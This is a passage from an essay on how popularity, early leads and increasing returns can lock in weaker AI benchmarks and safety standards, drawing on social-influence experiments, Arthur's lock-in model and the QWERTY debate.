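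Van de Rijt also looked at the experiment in which Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts. The inversion had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs that swapped counts, and in all 20 the better song then gained on the worse one. Later visitors downloaded even the song that had fallen from first place to last more often than the song it had swapped with, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

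The language models that Hashemi and colleagues tested in the music experiment corrected themselves less reliably than people did. With a sorted list, the average change between the first and second halves was close to zero, and the direction of change varied by model and world. A developer that let AI agents pick its benchmarks from a list of popular ones could not count on the correction seen in people.

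### Seven choices with a false start

To see whether popular mistakes correct themselves completely, van de Rijt ran a new experiment with about 5,000 online participants. Each made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two environmental proposals. He picked pairs that people found hard to decide between, which should make participants easier to influence. In a control group of 529 who saw no popularity information, between 31% and 41% chose the less appealing option, A. Another 3,457 participants saw running counts that began with a large invented lead for A, with 100 to 138 choices for A and 7 to 9 for B.

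The first 100 of these participants chose A about half the time, far below its displayed share of roughly 93%. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and later participants preferred B on all seven questions. Another group of 550 saw the same false starting figures but could not always choose freely.

| Choice | A's share, no counts | A's share, false start | A's share, false start and limited exposure |
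|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38.3% | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Wallpaper | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Visual test | 31.2% | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Modern art | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Music | 40.7% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Election candidates | 39.6% | 42.6% | 53.6% |
| Environmental proposals | 31.0% | 35.5% | 55.1% |

The second column of figures is the best evidence against premise 2 of the lock-in argument, that influence near an even split can outweigh a difference in appeal. On every question, A's displayed share fell from 93% to 51% and kept falling. But B led by at least 18 percentage points in the control group on every question, so the result doesn't show what happens when two options are closer in appeal. Each question also had only one run with the false start.

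In the last column, participants could choose only from what two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the program recorded another choice for A automatically. With A at 93%, only about 13% of participants had a real choice, and the figures show what people chose when they had one. If A's share is s and people with a real choice pick A with probability c, the next recorded choice is A with probability

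s² + 2s(1 − s)c

When exposure is limited, A's share grows if more than half of the newcomers who get to choose between the options pick A. At a 93% share, few newcomers get to choose, so A needs only a bare majority of those few to hold its share. If everyone could see both options, it would need 93% of all newcomers. A won a majority of those who got to choose for the election candidates and the environmental proposals, and van de Rijt counts both cases as lock-in.

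### Hard questions

Lock-in can also occur when both options are visible. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) had groups answer two-option quiz questions one person at a time. Online groups of 100 eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. On difficult questions, wrong majorities did not tend to shrink, and EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020) reports that they remained after 100 answers.

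Difficulty here is the share of people who answer wrongly on their own, so on a difficult question the right answer has only a small advantage in appeal. In an appendix, Frey and van de Rijt calculate that, at one fairly strong level of influence, a question that 30% of people get wrong independently has only one stable outcome, with nearly everyone right. If 40% get it wrong, there is a second stable outcome, with 81% wrong. Yang and Grenier found signs of two such outcomes in three earlier experiments in which people answered in turn. On questions that 40 to 60% of people got right independently, the groups' results clustered around two values when members could see each other's answers, and around one when they could not.

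These groups were much smaller than van de Rijt's group of 3,457, so some of the wrong majorities might eventually have reversed. Still, together the results suggest that people correct a popular mistake when the better option is clearly more appealing, but may not when the two are close. A popular but inferior benchmark may therefore persist if it looks much like the better one to the people choosing between them.

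Influence can also help when most people would be wrong on their own. On such questions, groups of 100 reached a correct majority 30% of the time when members saw earlier answers and 9% of the time when they did not.

### Conditions for correction in AI

Van de Rijt limits his conclusion to settings where popularity does not make an option more useful, where people can still find and choose the unpopular one, and where nobody punishes them for choosing it. He expects lock-in mainly where one of these conditions fails.

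The condition about usefulness is doubtful for benchmarks, because adopters need comparable scores, which increases the influence of popularity when a benchmark is already widely used. The condition is less doubtful for safety standards.

Visibility is a matter of degree. Anyone can download a public benchmark, but only if they have heard of it. A researcher who learns about benchmarks from the last few papers she read is close to the limited-exposure group, unlike one who consults a full catalogue. Safety standards are fewer than benchmarks and easier to find.

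Researchers who prefer a less popular benchmark usually face only a mild penalty, since they can satisfy a reviewer by also reporting results on the popular one. A company that departs from the official European standards can face a heavier burden, because it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

Participants in the experiments could also form an opinion with almost no effort. They could tell at a glance which wallpaper they preferred, and each player in the urn game got a free draw, but finding out whether a benchmark is valid may take weeks. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people copy more when they have to pay for private information, because relying on others saves the expense. In the urn game, players with contrary evidence did most of the correcting. An adopter who never examines B has no such evidence, and so no reason to go against a majority for A.

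## What happens when the weaker option takes a narrow lead

A lead of 51 to 49 is hardly evidence that A is better than B. Someone who treated popularity purely as evidence would ignore it, and in van de Rijt's experiment A's share fell past 51% on every question without stalling there. But some people choose whichever option is ahead, however small its lead.

Suppose that of every 100 adopters, 35 always choose A, 45 always choose B, and 20 choose whichever is ahead. A gets 35 of the next 100 choices while it is behind, but 55 once it is ahead, even by one. A can therefore keep a majority it won by luck, although more people prefer B.

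This 20-point jump is the marginal majority effect. Gelastopoulos and colleagues (preprint 2024; *Science Advances*, February 2026) show that lock-in is possible whenever the jump is bigger than the difference in appeal between the two options.

### When the jump is big enough

They write the influence curve as a continuous part plus a jump at 50%:

f(x) = g(x) + (M/2) × u(x)

Here x is A's popularity and f(x) is the probability that the next adopter chooses A. The continuous part, g, covers people's own preferences and any gradual response to popularity. The step u is 1 when A is ahead, −1 when A is behind and 0 when they are tied, so M is the full height of the jump. In the example, M is 0.20 and g is 0.45 at every level of popularity.

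The difference in appeal, d, is the probability of choosing B minus the probability of choosing A when the two are equally popular. A's probability at that point is g(0.5), so

d = 1 − 2g(0.5)

If the 20 followers split evenly at a tie, B gets 55 choices in 100 and A gets 45, which makes d 0.10.

The proof that M > d is enough for lock-in is short:

1. At an even split, the next adopter chooses A with probability g(0.5), which equals 0.5 − d/2.
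2. Just past 50%, the jump adds M/2, so the probability becomes 0.5 + (M − d)/2.
3. If M is greater than d, this is more than 50%. A rise in A's popularity never makes people less likely to choose it, so at every share between 50% and 0.5 + (M − d)/2, newcomers choose A more often than earlier adopters did. A's share therefore tends to grow.
4. Even if everyone so far had chosen A, some newcomers would still choose B. Somewhere between the narrow lead and 100%, then, the curve must come back down through the diagonal, and at that point A's majority is stable.

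A theorem that Hill, Lane and Sudderth proved in 1980 implies that A's share has a positive chance of settling at any such point.

The same 20 followers are not enough if B is much more appealing:

| | d = 0.10 | d = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters in 100 who always choose A | 35 | 25 |
| Adopters in 100 who always choose B | 45 | 55 |
| Adopters in 100 who choose the leader | 20 | 20 |
| A's share of new choices when it is ahead | 55% | 45% |
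| A's share of new choices when it is behind | 35% | 25% |
| Where A's popularity settles | Near 55% if it gets ahead and stays there, near 35% if not | Near 25% |

When d is 0.30, A loses ground even while it leads. On average, a lead of 51 to 49 would disappear after about 20 more adopters, and a lead of 510 to 490 after about 200. In a population like this one, A's lead can last only if the followers outnumber B's surplus of loyal supporters. That surplus is 10 in 100 when d is 0.10 and 30 in 100 when d is 0.30.

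M and d can't both be large, because their sum never exceeds 1. If d is more than 0.5, no jump could protect a narrow lead for A. One of Frey and van de Rijt's geometry questions, about the size of a red square, is an example. About 85% of people who answered it alone got it wrong, so d was about 0.7. The right answer was the less appealing one, so a narrow lead for it would not have lasted.

Lock-in can also occur without a jump, as on Yang and Grenier's S-shaped curve, but a gradual response barely helps an option with a narrow lead. It also tends to produce lopsided outcomes. In an example from Gelastopoulos and colleagues, with d at 0.2, A ends up with either nearly the whole market or almost none of it.

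A stable majority of 55% for the less appealing option is almost impossible unless the curve has something like a jump. The curve lies below the diagonal at 50%, so for 55% to be stable, it would have to rise above the diagonal and flatten out again within five percentage points.

### Why a narrow lead hardens

When d is 0.10, A's lead doesn't grow into a monopoly, because all the followers have already joined by the time A reaches 51%. The 45 adopters in 100 who prefer B keep choosing it, so even if A's share rose to 70%, newcomers would still choose A only 55% of the time, and its share would drift back toward 55%. Economists who study increasing returns usually expect the winner to take nearly everything, so a market that stayed split 55 to 45 for years would not look locked in to them, although it might be.

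A's lead becomes safer with time. If we count the lead in adopters rather than as a share, each new choice moves it up or down by one. While A is ahead, the lead goes up with probability 0.55 and down with probability 0.45, so it tends to grow by about ten for every 100 new adopters. For B to overtake, an unlucky run has to cancel the whole lead, and each additional adopter in A's lead multiplies the chance of that by 9/11.

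| Choices so far, A to B | A's share | Chance that A ends up with a lasting majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | – | 24% |
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 49% |
| 102 to 98 | 51% | 66% |
| 255 to 245 | 51% | 90% |
| 510 to 490 | 51% | 99% |

If 20% of adopters follow the leader and B's advantage in appeal is ten points, the weaker option's lead of 51 to 49 has roughly an even chance of becoming permanent. After a thousand choices, the same 51% share is almost certain to become permanent. If B's advantage were 30 points (d = 0.30), the chance in every row would be zero.

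Gelastopoulos and colleagues use the same kind of random walk to prove a general minimum for the chance of lock-in when M exceeds d and no one has chosen yet:

2(M − d)(1 − d) / ((1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M)

With M at 0.20 and d at 0.10, this gives about 13%. The 24% in the table is higher because the proof assumes that nobody chooses A once it has fallen behind, whereas in the example 35 people in 100 still do.

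These calculations assume that people respond only to A's share, regardless of how many choices it is based on. The appendix to Frey and van de Rijt's paper suggests that this is not quite true. In their groups of 100, a rise in the right answer's share from 50% to 60% multiplied the odds that the next person would choose it by about 1.27 among the first 50 participants and by about 1.45 among the last 50. People seem to give a percentage more weight when it is based on more votes, which is reasonable if the votes are independent. If so, an early lead is more fragile than the table implies, and a late lead is more secure. The theory's long-run results still hold as long as the influence curve describes how late adopters behave.

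### Lock-in in three experiments

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested whether real choices behave this way by reanalysing three experiments in which people chose one after another between two options. One was van de Rijt's experiment with seven choices and a false start, in which B always won. Another was Frey and van de Rijt's quiz, whose 30 questions included judging which of two shapes was larger, picking out the painting by van Gogh, and working out angles.

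Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran the third experiment, described in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. Participants in the United States first reported whether they were Democrats or Republicans, then agreed or disagreed with 20 statements on social issues. Before answering, those in the eight influence worlds saw which party's supporters had agreed more often so far, but not by how much. The text was red or blue to match the party. Partisan divisions were much larger in these worlds than among people who answered without this information.

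Lock-in has a slightly different meaning in this design. If Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree with a statement when deciding on their own, a world where Republicans ended up agreeing more counts as lock-in.

| | van de Rijt | Macy and colleagues | Frey and van de Rijt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7, mostly matters of taste | 20 political statements | 30 with a right answer |
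| Worlds per question used to look for lock-in | 2 | 8 | 10 or 15 |
| Participants per world | about 530 and 3,500 | about 230 | 100 |
| What participants saw | Number of choices for each option | Which party agreed more | Number of choices for each answer |
| Questions that locked in | 0 | 19 | 13 |

Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated d from the control groups. They estimated M by comparing how often people chose A when its share was between 50% and 60% with how often people chose it when its share was between 40% and 50%. They counted a question as locked in if A had a majority at the end of at least one world.

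Of the 29 questions where M was greater than d, 28 locked in, compared with 5 of the 26 where it was not. Two other questions had no data for estimating M, and neither locked in. These published figures supersede those in the 2024 preprint, which were 27 of 28 and 5 of 29. The published counts for the separate experiments add up to 32 questions with lock-in rather than 33, but a difference of one question would not change the pattern.

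The condition also explains why the experiments had seemed to disagree. In van de Rijt's experiment, the jump was between about 0.06 and 0.17 on four of the seven questions and small or absent on the other three, while d was at least 0.18 on all of them. For Macy and colleagues' statements, the jumps were as large as 0.35 and the differences in appeal were mostly small. In the quiz, both quantities varied widely, and so did the outcomes.

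Van de Rijt's participants saw plain counts in fixed positions, with nothing to draw attention to the leader, so some people evidently work out for themselves which option is ahead and respond to that. Gelastopoulos and colleagues point out that the average curve can jump only if the behaviour of at least some individuals also jumps, or very nearly does, because averaging smooth curves gives another smooth curve.

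### Chance majorities and other doubts

The criterion of lock-in in "at least one world" is easy to meet. Across individual worlds, the less appealing option still finished ahead far more often where M exceeded d (103 of 280, or 37%) than where it did not (8 of 249, or 3%). But even when the condition for lock-in held, the more appealing option usually won, as one would expect from the theory when luck has to put A ahead first.

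The theory's minimum probabilities imply that A should have finished ahead in at least 32 of the 280 worlds. A finished ahead in 103, but any number from 32 up would have fit the theory, so this was not a demanding test.

A more serious problem is that A can finish ahead in a short experiment without any social influence. Suppose each of 100 people has a 45% chance of choosing A, and nobody sees the others' choices. A will still end with a majority about 13% of the time. In ten such worlds, there is about a three in four chance that A wins a majority at least once, in which case the question would count as locked in. M is most likely to exceed d on questions where d is small, so the condition would pick out many of these chance majorities even if the jump had no effect. Some of them might also have disappeared if the experiment had run longer, as Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

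They therefore compared their condition with a simpler theory in which only d matters. Across the 55 questions, M − d explained lock-in better than d alone, scoring 0.72 against 0.56 on a measure of fit from 0 to 1. The difference came mainly from questions where d was between 0.2 and 0.35. Chance is a poor explanation for lock-in there, because with d at 0.25, A would win a majority of 100 independent choices less than 1% of the time. These questions are the best evidence that the jump itself matters, though there are few of them.

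Estimating M and counting lock-ins from the same data could also have overstated the support for the theory. In a supplement to the preprint, Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated M from some of the worlds and looked for lock-in in the others, leaving out van de Rijt's experiment because it had only two worlds. Over 100 random splits, an average of 81% of the questions with M above d locked in, compared with 20% of the rest. The relationship persists but is weaker than in the full data. Some weakening was likely anyway, because lock-in has fewer chances to appear in fewer worlds.

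M is also hard to measure. Comparing shares of 40–50% with shares of 50–60% can make a smooth but steep curve look like a jump. A curve that rose one percentage point for every percentage point of popularity would appear to jump by about 0.10, even with no break at 50%. The estimates stayed fairly stable when Gelastopoulos and colleagues used narrower ranges, which suggests that most of the rise happens close to 50%. But some of the quiz estimates are based on very little data. On the one question where the influence curve predicted lock-in and none occurred, the prediction depended on four participants.

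More than half of the questions that locked in come from Macy and colleagues, whose participants saw only who was ahead. They saw the same message at 51% and at 95%, so they could not respond differently to the two, and the jump was part of the design. Party loyalty probably made it larger. The experiment is good evidence that lock-in follows when people know only who leads, but not that people respond this way when they can see the numbers. The quiz is more relevant to that second claim because its participants saw full counts, and the jump still exceeded 0.15 on 8 of the 28 questions with usable data.

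### Labels, defaults and benchmarks

Macy and colleagues showed their participants only which option was leading. A catalogue of AI benchmarks that labelled one of them "most used" would give adopters the same kind of information, as would a launch announcement that called A "the standard coding benchmark". If A's share fell from 60% to 51%, adopters who followed the counts could see B catching up and might take it more seriously, but those who saw only the label would notice nothing until B had overtaken A. Macy and colleagues pointed out that their own design had this effect, because showing only the leader prevents the signal from weakening gradually, and that weakening would otherwise help a minority recover.

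Default settings can work in the same way, but only if they follow popularity. Suppose an evaluation tool runs the coding benchmark with the most users unless someone changes the setting. The default then switches at 50%, and everyone who never touches the settings adds to M. If the tool's maintainers instead chose A years ago and never changed the default, A gets the same help whether it is ahead or behind. That help adds to A's appeal rather than to M, and it alone might keep A in the majority.

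Lists sorted by popularity also produce a jump, because the top place switches when one option overtakes another. The condition M > d applies to a contest between two options. With more than two benchmarks, every change of rank could produce a jump. Gelastopoulos and colleagues note that no general mathematical theory yet covers markets with many options in which people respond to both rank and the size of a lead.

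Nobody has measured M or d for people who choose AI benchmarks or safety standards. The experiments give some reason to expect a sizeable M. The jump was largest on the geometry questions, which required knowledge that many participants lacked, smaller on the art questions, and smaller still where people could judge by eye. It also tended to be small on matters of taste. Judging whether a benchmark is valid is more like solving an unfamiliar geometry problem than stating a preference. The difficulty of judging validity could also make d small, since people who can't tell which benchmark is better have little reason to prefer B on their own.

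Adopters also have more at stake than quiz participants, which might make them less likely to follow earlier choices. In Frey and van de Rijt's groups of 15, participants responded about a third less strongly to earlier answers when their rewards depended only on their own performance than under a mixed reward scheme. Developers that use a benchmark to make their own engineering decisions are in a similar position, because a misleading result would harm their work. This doesn't apply to developers that mainly want a number for a press release.

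A fairly simple experiment could measure M and d directly. While two benchmarks were nearly tied, a catalogue could randomly assign visitors to see a "most used" label on A, the same label on B, or no label. The difference in A's share between the two labelled groups would estimate M for that label, and the unlabelled group's choices would estimate d. With about 1,000 people in each group, the experiment could detect a ten-point difference between M and d. That is probably more people than choose benchmarks at all the leading developers combined, so most participants would have to be ordinary researchers and engineers.

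## When adoption itself makes an option more valuable

A "most used" label can lead a quiz participant to the wrong answer, but a developer choosing a benchmark may have a better reason to follow it, since readers can compare a score on a widely used benchmark with more of the other scores they know. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once most people drive on the left, a new driver is right to do the same, even if she learns that the first few drivers picked that side by accident.

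Increasing returns therefore weaken the correction seen in the experiments, where people drifted back to the better option because they preferred it and lost nothing by saying so. When popularity makes A more useful, even people who would have preferred B can be better off with A.

In many markets, however, success makes an option less attractive to the next adopter. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* illustrates these diminishing returns with hydropower in Norway. Good dam sites are limited there, so hydropower becomes more expensive as it expands, and it ends up sharing the market with petroleum.

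### Two kinds of adopter

Arthur's model appeared in its final form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time, choose A or B, and keep their choice for good. They know the current payoffs. Half of them naturally lean towards A and half towards B, but either option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. With the numbers that Puffert adapts from the 1989 article, the payoffs are:

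| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who leans towards A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Adopter who leans towards B | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

Write nA and nB for the numbers of earlier adopters. Someone who leans towards B will choose A when

8 + 0.1 × nA > 10 + 0.1 × nB

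which is the same as

nA − nB > (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20

The break-even lead is thus the strength of an adopter's natural preference divided by the value that each earlier adopter adds. If A leads by 79 to 60, an adopter who leans towards B would get 15.9 from A and 16 from B, so she chooses B. At 81 to 60, A would give her 16.1, so she chooses A. From then on everyone chooses A, and each choice increases its lead.

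Before that point, everyone follows their natural preference, so A's lead depends only on who happens to arrive. Each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower it by one. If the supply of adopters is unlimited, one side is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, which takes about 440 adopters on average.

Arthur notes that the lead drifts in one direction if one group is larger. Suppose that 55 adopters in 100 lean towards B, which gives B the same ten-point advantage in appeal as in the earlier example with 20 followers. A standard formula for random walks, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies to this case, gives the chance that A takes the whole market:

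| Choices so far, A to B | If 50 in 100 lean towards A | If 45 in 100 lean towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 51 to 49 | 55% | 2% |
| 255 to 245 | 74% | 11% |
| 510 to 490 | 98% | 82% |

When 20 adopters in 100 followed the leader, the less appealing option had roughly an even chance of keeping a lead of 51 to 49. When adoption itself adds value, that chance is 2%, because two extra adopters add only 0.2 to A's payoff, which is too little to change anyone's choice. Whether increasing returns protect an option depends on how many adopters it leads by, rather than on its share. A 51% share is a lead of two among 100 adopters and 200 among 10,000.

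The danger of lock-in is greater if each adopter adds more value. If each added 1 point, the break-even lead would be 2, and a lead of 3 would be permanent. Some adopters may also add more value than others. Most readers want to compare a new AI model with a handful of leading ones, so one leading developer's decision to report scores on A could add as much value as dozens of smaller users.

The strength of people's preferences matters as well as how many people hold them. If those who lean towards A preferred it by 4 points instead of 2, B would need a lead of 41 to win them over, while A would still need a lead of 21 to win over B's supporters. If the two groups were the same size, A would win about two times in three. A minority of benchmark users with a strong practical reason to prefer A could therefore have more influence on the outcome than a larger group with a mild preference for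 B.

### Four properties of the market

Arthur identifies four properties of markets with increasing returns, one of which is that the outcome depends on early events. Two markets with the same adopters can end up with different winners because the adopters arrived in a different order. Under diminishing returns, the order wouldn't matter in the long run, because everyone would choose the other option whenever one got too far ahead, and the market would always approach an even split.

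The outcome is also unpredictable. Someone who knew every payoff but not the order in which adopters arrived could predict that one option would take the whole market, but not which one. This makes the result hard to explain afterwards. People tend to look for the quality that made the winner superior, but in this model there may be no such quality.

Inflexibility means that small incentives stop working once the market has locked in. If A leads by 100, even adopters who lean towards B get 8 points more from A, so a 1-point subsidy for choosing B would change nothing. A 13-point subsidy would make everyone choose B, and if it lasted long enough, B would lock in instead. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep both options in use is on a "razor-edge" between having no effect and driving out the leader.

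The last property is possible inefficiency, as in the earlier example where everyone chooses A because it starts out better, although B improves three times as fast. Arthur's payoffs, which Puffert reproduces, are the same for every adopter:

| Earlier adopters of the same option | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

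Over the first hundred adopters, A yields 1,495 points in total. B would have yielded 1,885.

Starting the market on B would have taken only 63 points of compensation. The first adopter would have needed 6 points, the second 5.7, and so on until the twenty-first, who would have been indifferent. After 90 people have adopted A, the same policy would have to give 50 adopters a total of about 380 points. This fits Arthur's advice that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset.

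After 90 adoptions of A, though, switching to B may not be worth it. If all later adopters chose B, their combined benefit would be lower than if they had all chosen A, until about 150 of them had arrived. A benchmark that will saturate within two years may not have that many adopters left. In that case, switching would leave the field worse off than staying with A, even though the early choice of A was a mistake.

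Liebowitz and Margolis, the main critics of this theory, argue that far-sighted people have an incentive to prevent such mistakes. According to Puffert, they say B's supplier could sell below cost until enough people used B, then raise the price to recover the loss. Puffert replies that early adopters and suppliers often don't know which option will improve faster. The critics' remedy also requires someone who can profit from B's success. The maker of a free public benchmark can't raise its price later, although a wealthy developer or a foundation might pay to promote it for other reasons.

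### Expectations and the problem of moving together

Adopters in Arthur's model look only at past choices, but a company choosing a safety standard also wants to know whether auditors and customers will still recognise it in five years. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analyses markets in which buyers value a product partly for the number of other users they expect it to have. Such expectations can fulfil themselves, because buyers who all expect the same product to prevail will all choose it, whichever product that is. Arthur observes that this can happen even when the expectations are "founded on very little". An announcement that major developers will adopt a standard could therefore help it before any of them has done so.

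Compatibility can reduce the need to guess which product will become popular, because users of two compatible products get the benefits of one large network. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, because it would share their advantage with smaller rivals. Two benchmarks, A and B, can become partly compatible if the same models have scores on both. Readers who know how ten models did on A and on B can make some sense of a new score on either. The makers of B can often produce this overlap by running the models themselves, without the consent of A's makers.

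Even if everyone would gain from a move to B, they might all wait for someone else to go first. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explained in 1985 when this can happen. Suppose users decide in turn, and all know that everyone prefers a complete move to B. The last user will move if the rest have. The second-to-last user can foresee this and will move too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first, so everyone moves. But if users are unsure how much the others want to move, each may be willing to follow but not to go first. If they do all want to move, talking to each other solves this problem.

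Moving gradually creates a different obstacle. The first developer to abandon A publishes scores that readers can compare with very few others, while the tenth loses almost no comparability. Farrell and Saloner showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) that early movers bear a disproportionate share of the temporary disadvantages of incompatibility, which can prevent a move that would be worthwhile overall. They also found that a market can move too readily, because people who choose the new standard may ignore the losses of those who remain on the old one. For example, some researchers might need a long, unbroken series of scores on A, which they would lose if everyone else switched to B.

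### Moving together in the laboratory

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested whether people get stuck in this way. Eighty participants played in groups of four. Each group had two players of one type and two of another, like two buyers and two sellers who need to meet in the same marketplace. Each market lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available in the first five rounds, and participants could choose between two platforms in each of the remaining ten.

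None of the sixty markets got stuck on the worse platform. Even when the better platform entered late and charged a higher fee, it reached 90% of the market within four rounds, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) concluded from the experiment that the theory of inferior lock-in "probably should be laid to rest".

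The payoffs, reproduced in *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), suggest a narrower conclusion. In one version, each participant earned 7 points a round after fees if all four used the worse platform, and 9 if all four used the better one. Anyone who moved to the better platform alone would earn only 1. If one buyer and one seller moved together, they would still earn 7 each, so half the group could switch without losing anything. The two left behind would drop to 5 each and could earn 9 by following.

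Other features of the experiment helped too. The experimenters told everyone the payoffs and read the instructions aloud, so participants knew which platform was better and that the others knew it too. They all wanted the same outcome, and if an attempt to move failed, they could go back in the next round. Developers choosing a benchmark, however, may disagree about which one is better, and if only a few switch, their new scores can't be compared with the rest of the field's.

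Users also hadn't improved the worse platform or built tools for it during its five-round monopoly, so it was no more useful in round six than in round one. Bozzo (2009) objected that these payoffs don't fit increasing returns from learning through use or from products built around a technology. Hossain and Morgan tested whether people can coordinate a move when the old option has no accumulated advantage, so they did not test Arthur's model, in which such an advantage causes lock-in.

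Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 48 students in Norway and got nearly the same result. Another 60 students played with one number changed in each payoff table: a seller who was alone with both buyers on the worse platform would now earn 24 before fees instead of 13. In the version described above, the better platform's share fell from over 80% to under 30%. Under standard theory the change should not have mattered, because that situation couldn't last if everyone chose sensibly.

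Participants didn't settle on the worse platform either, so they failed to coordinate but weren't locked in. In the final markets, they changed their choice from the previous round in 27% of decisions under the changed payoffs, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland think that participants repeated whatever had recently paid well, and that occasional large rewards kept drawing them back to the worse platform. AI developers may face a similar temptation if they can claim a record by reporting results on a benchmark that their rivals don't use.

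When the worse platform had been available first, participants were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the original payoffs and 11 points less likely under the changed ones, though the first estimate is less certain. The head start seems to have had some effect even though the old platform gained nothing from its earlier use.

### Which advantages keep growing

Arthur's market ends with a single winner because the payoffs never stop rising. He acknowledges that two technologies can share a market if the returns level off. In the table where half the adopters lean each way, for example, an option might gain nothing more after its fiftieth adopter. Someone who leans towards B could then never get more than 13 points from A, and B would also give her 13 once it had 30 adopters. A could therefore shut B out only by getting far enough ahead before B reached 30.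 Once both options had passed 30, adopters would follow their preferences for good. If the returns stopped at 20 adopters, nobody would ever choose against their preference.

A weaker benchmark's lead is therefore safest when its advantages keep growing for a long time and a rival's makers can't supply them. The entries below are estimates, not measurements, based on how people use benchmarks and standards.

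| Source of increasing returns | When does it level off? | Could a rival's makers supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks** | | |
| Comparison with past scores | Once the main competing models have scores | Largely, by running those models |
| Published baselines, such as the scores of human experts | After one good set | Yes |
| Ready-made code for running the test | Once the code is reliable and works with common tools | Yes |
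| Readers who know the scale | When most of the audience knows it | Only slowly, through publicity |
| **Safety standards** | | |
| Trained auditors | When companies no longer have to wait for one | Partly, by paying for training |
| Templates for the required documents | After a few good examples | Yes |
| Mutual recognition | When every market a company sells in accepts the certificate | No, authorities and customers decide |

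None of these advantages grows without limit, so Arthur's result doesn't apply in its pure form. A lack of code and baselines might stop a new benchmark from getting started, but one well-funded team could provide both before launch. Templates also give a limited advantage, because a company that has documented its safety tests for one standard can probably reuse much of the work for another.

Past scores give an established benchmark less of an advantage than they seem to. A developer with a new model mostly wants to compare it with current rivals, and scores from three years ago help little with that. Old scores therefore lose their usefulness sooner than railway track does. Each new generation of models gives developers another chance to switch benchmarks together, much as each round did for participants in Hossain and Morgan's experiment. But they still have to agree on which benchmark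 to use. If four rivals are about to report on A, a fifth that reports only on B will have nothing to compare its score with.

The advantage of a familiar scale lasts longer. Journalists and customers who have learned that 80% on A is impressive may not want to learn what counts as impressive on B, and the makers of B can't do that for them. This advantage matters most in public announcements. An engineering team comparing two versions of its own model doesn't need outsiders to understand the scores, and it can get the comparisons it needs by running both versions on B.

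For standards, the first few trained auditors matter far more than later ones. A company can't get a certificate if nobody is qualified to issue it, but the hundredth auditor only shortens the wait or lowers the fee a little. Mutual recognition comes closest to the railway example, since every additional country that accepts a certificate can save an exporter another audit. That benefit could keep growing until a standard covers most of the world. Companies that sell only at home gain nothing from mutual recognition, so exporters could be locked into a standard that domestic firms remain free to leave.

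## What QWERTY and LIBOR show about entrenched standards

Economists debating whether an industry can get stuck on a worse standard have argued mostly about the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David used it in 1985 as his main example of lock-in. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that QWERTY was about as good as its rivals, so there was no mistake to explain. Their dispute produced a fairly exact definition of a market failure caused by early luck, and that definition also applies to AI benchmarks.

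### How QWERTY won, according to David

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. On his machine, each letter sat on a metal bar that swung up to the paper, and the bars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

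The United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon appeared that had no typebars to jam. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

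David's explanation starts with the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which its teachers developed on Remington's keyboard. A keyboard and a typist's skill are useful only when they match, which he calls technical interrelatedness. This led to economies of scale. As more offices owned QWERTY machines, students had more reason to learn QWERTY, and the growing number of QWERTY typists gave other offices more reason to buy the machines.

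Typists' investment in learning QWERTY was also hard to reverse. Changing the keys on a machine kept getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

David describes QWERTY's early lead as "quantitatively very slender" and suggests that self-fulfilling expectations magnified it. He thinks the industry settled on "the wrong system", and as evidence he cites the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak developed in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that a typist who switched to it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

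### Was Dvorak any better?

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". They summarize the evidence in *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996. They found a copy of the Navy study of the Dvorak keyboard with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont, after several major libraries had failed to find one.

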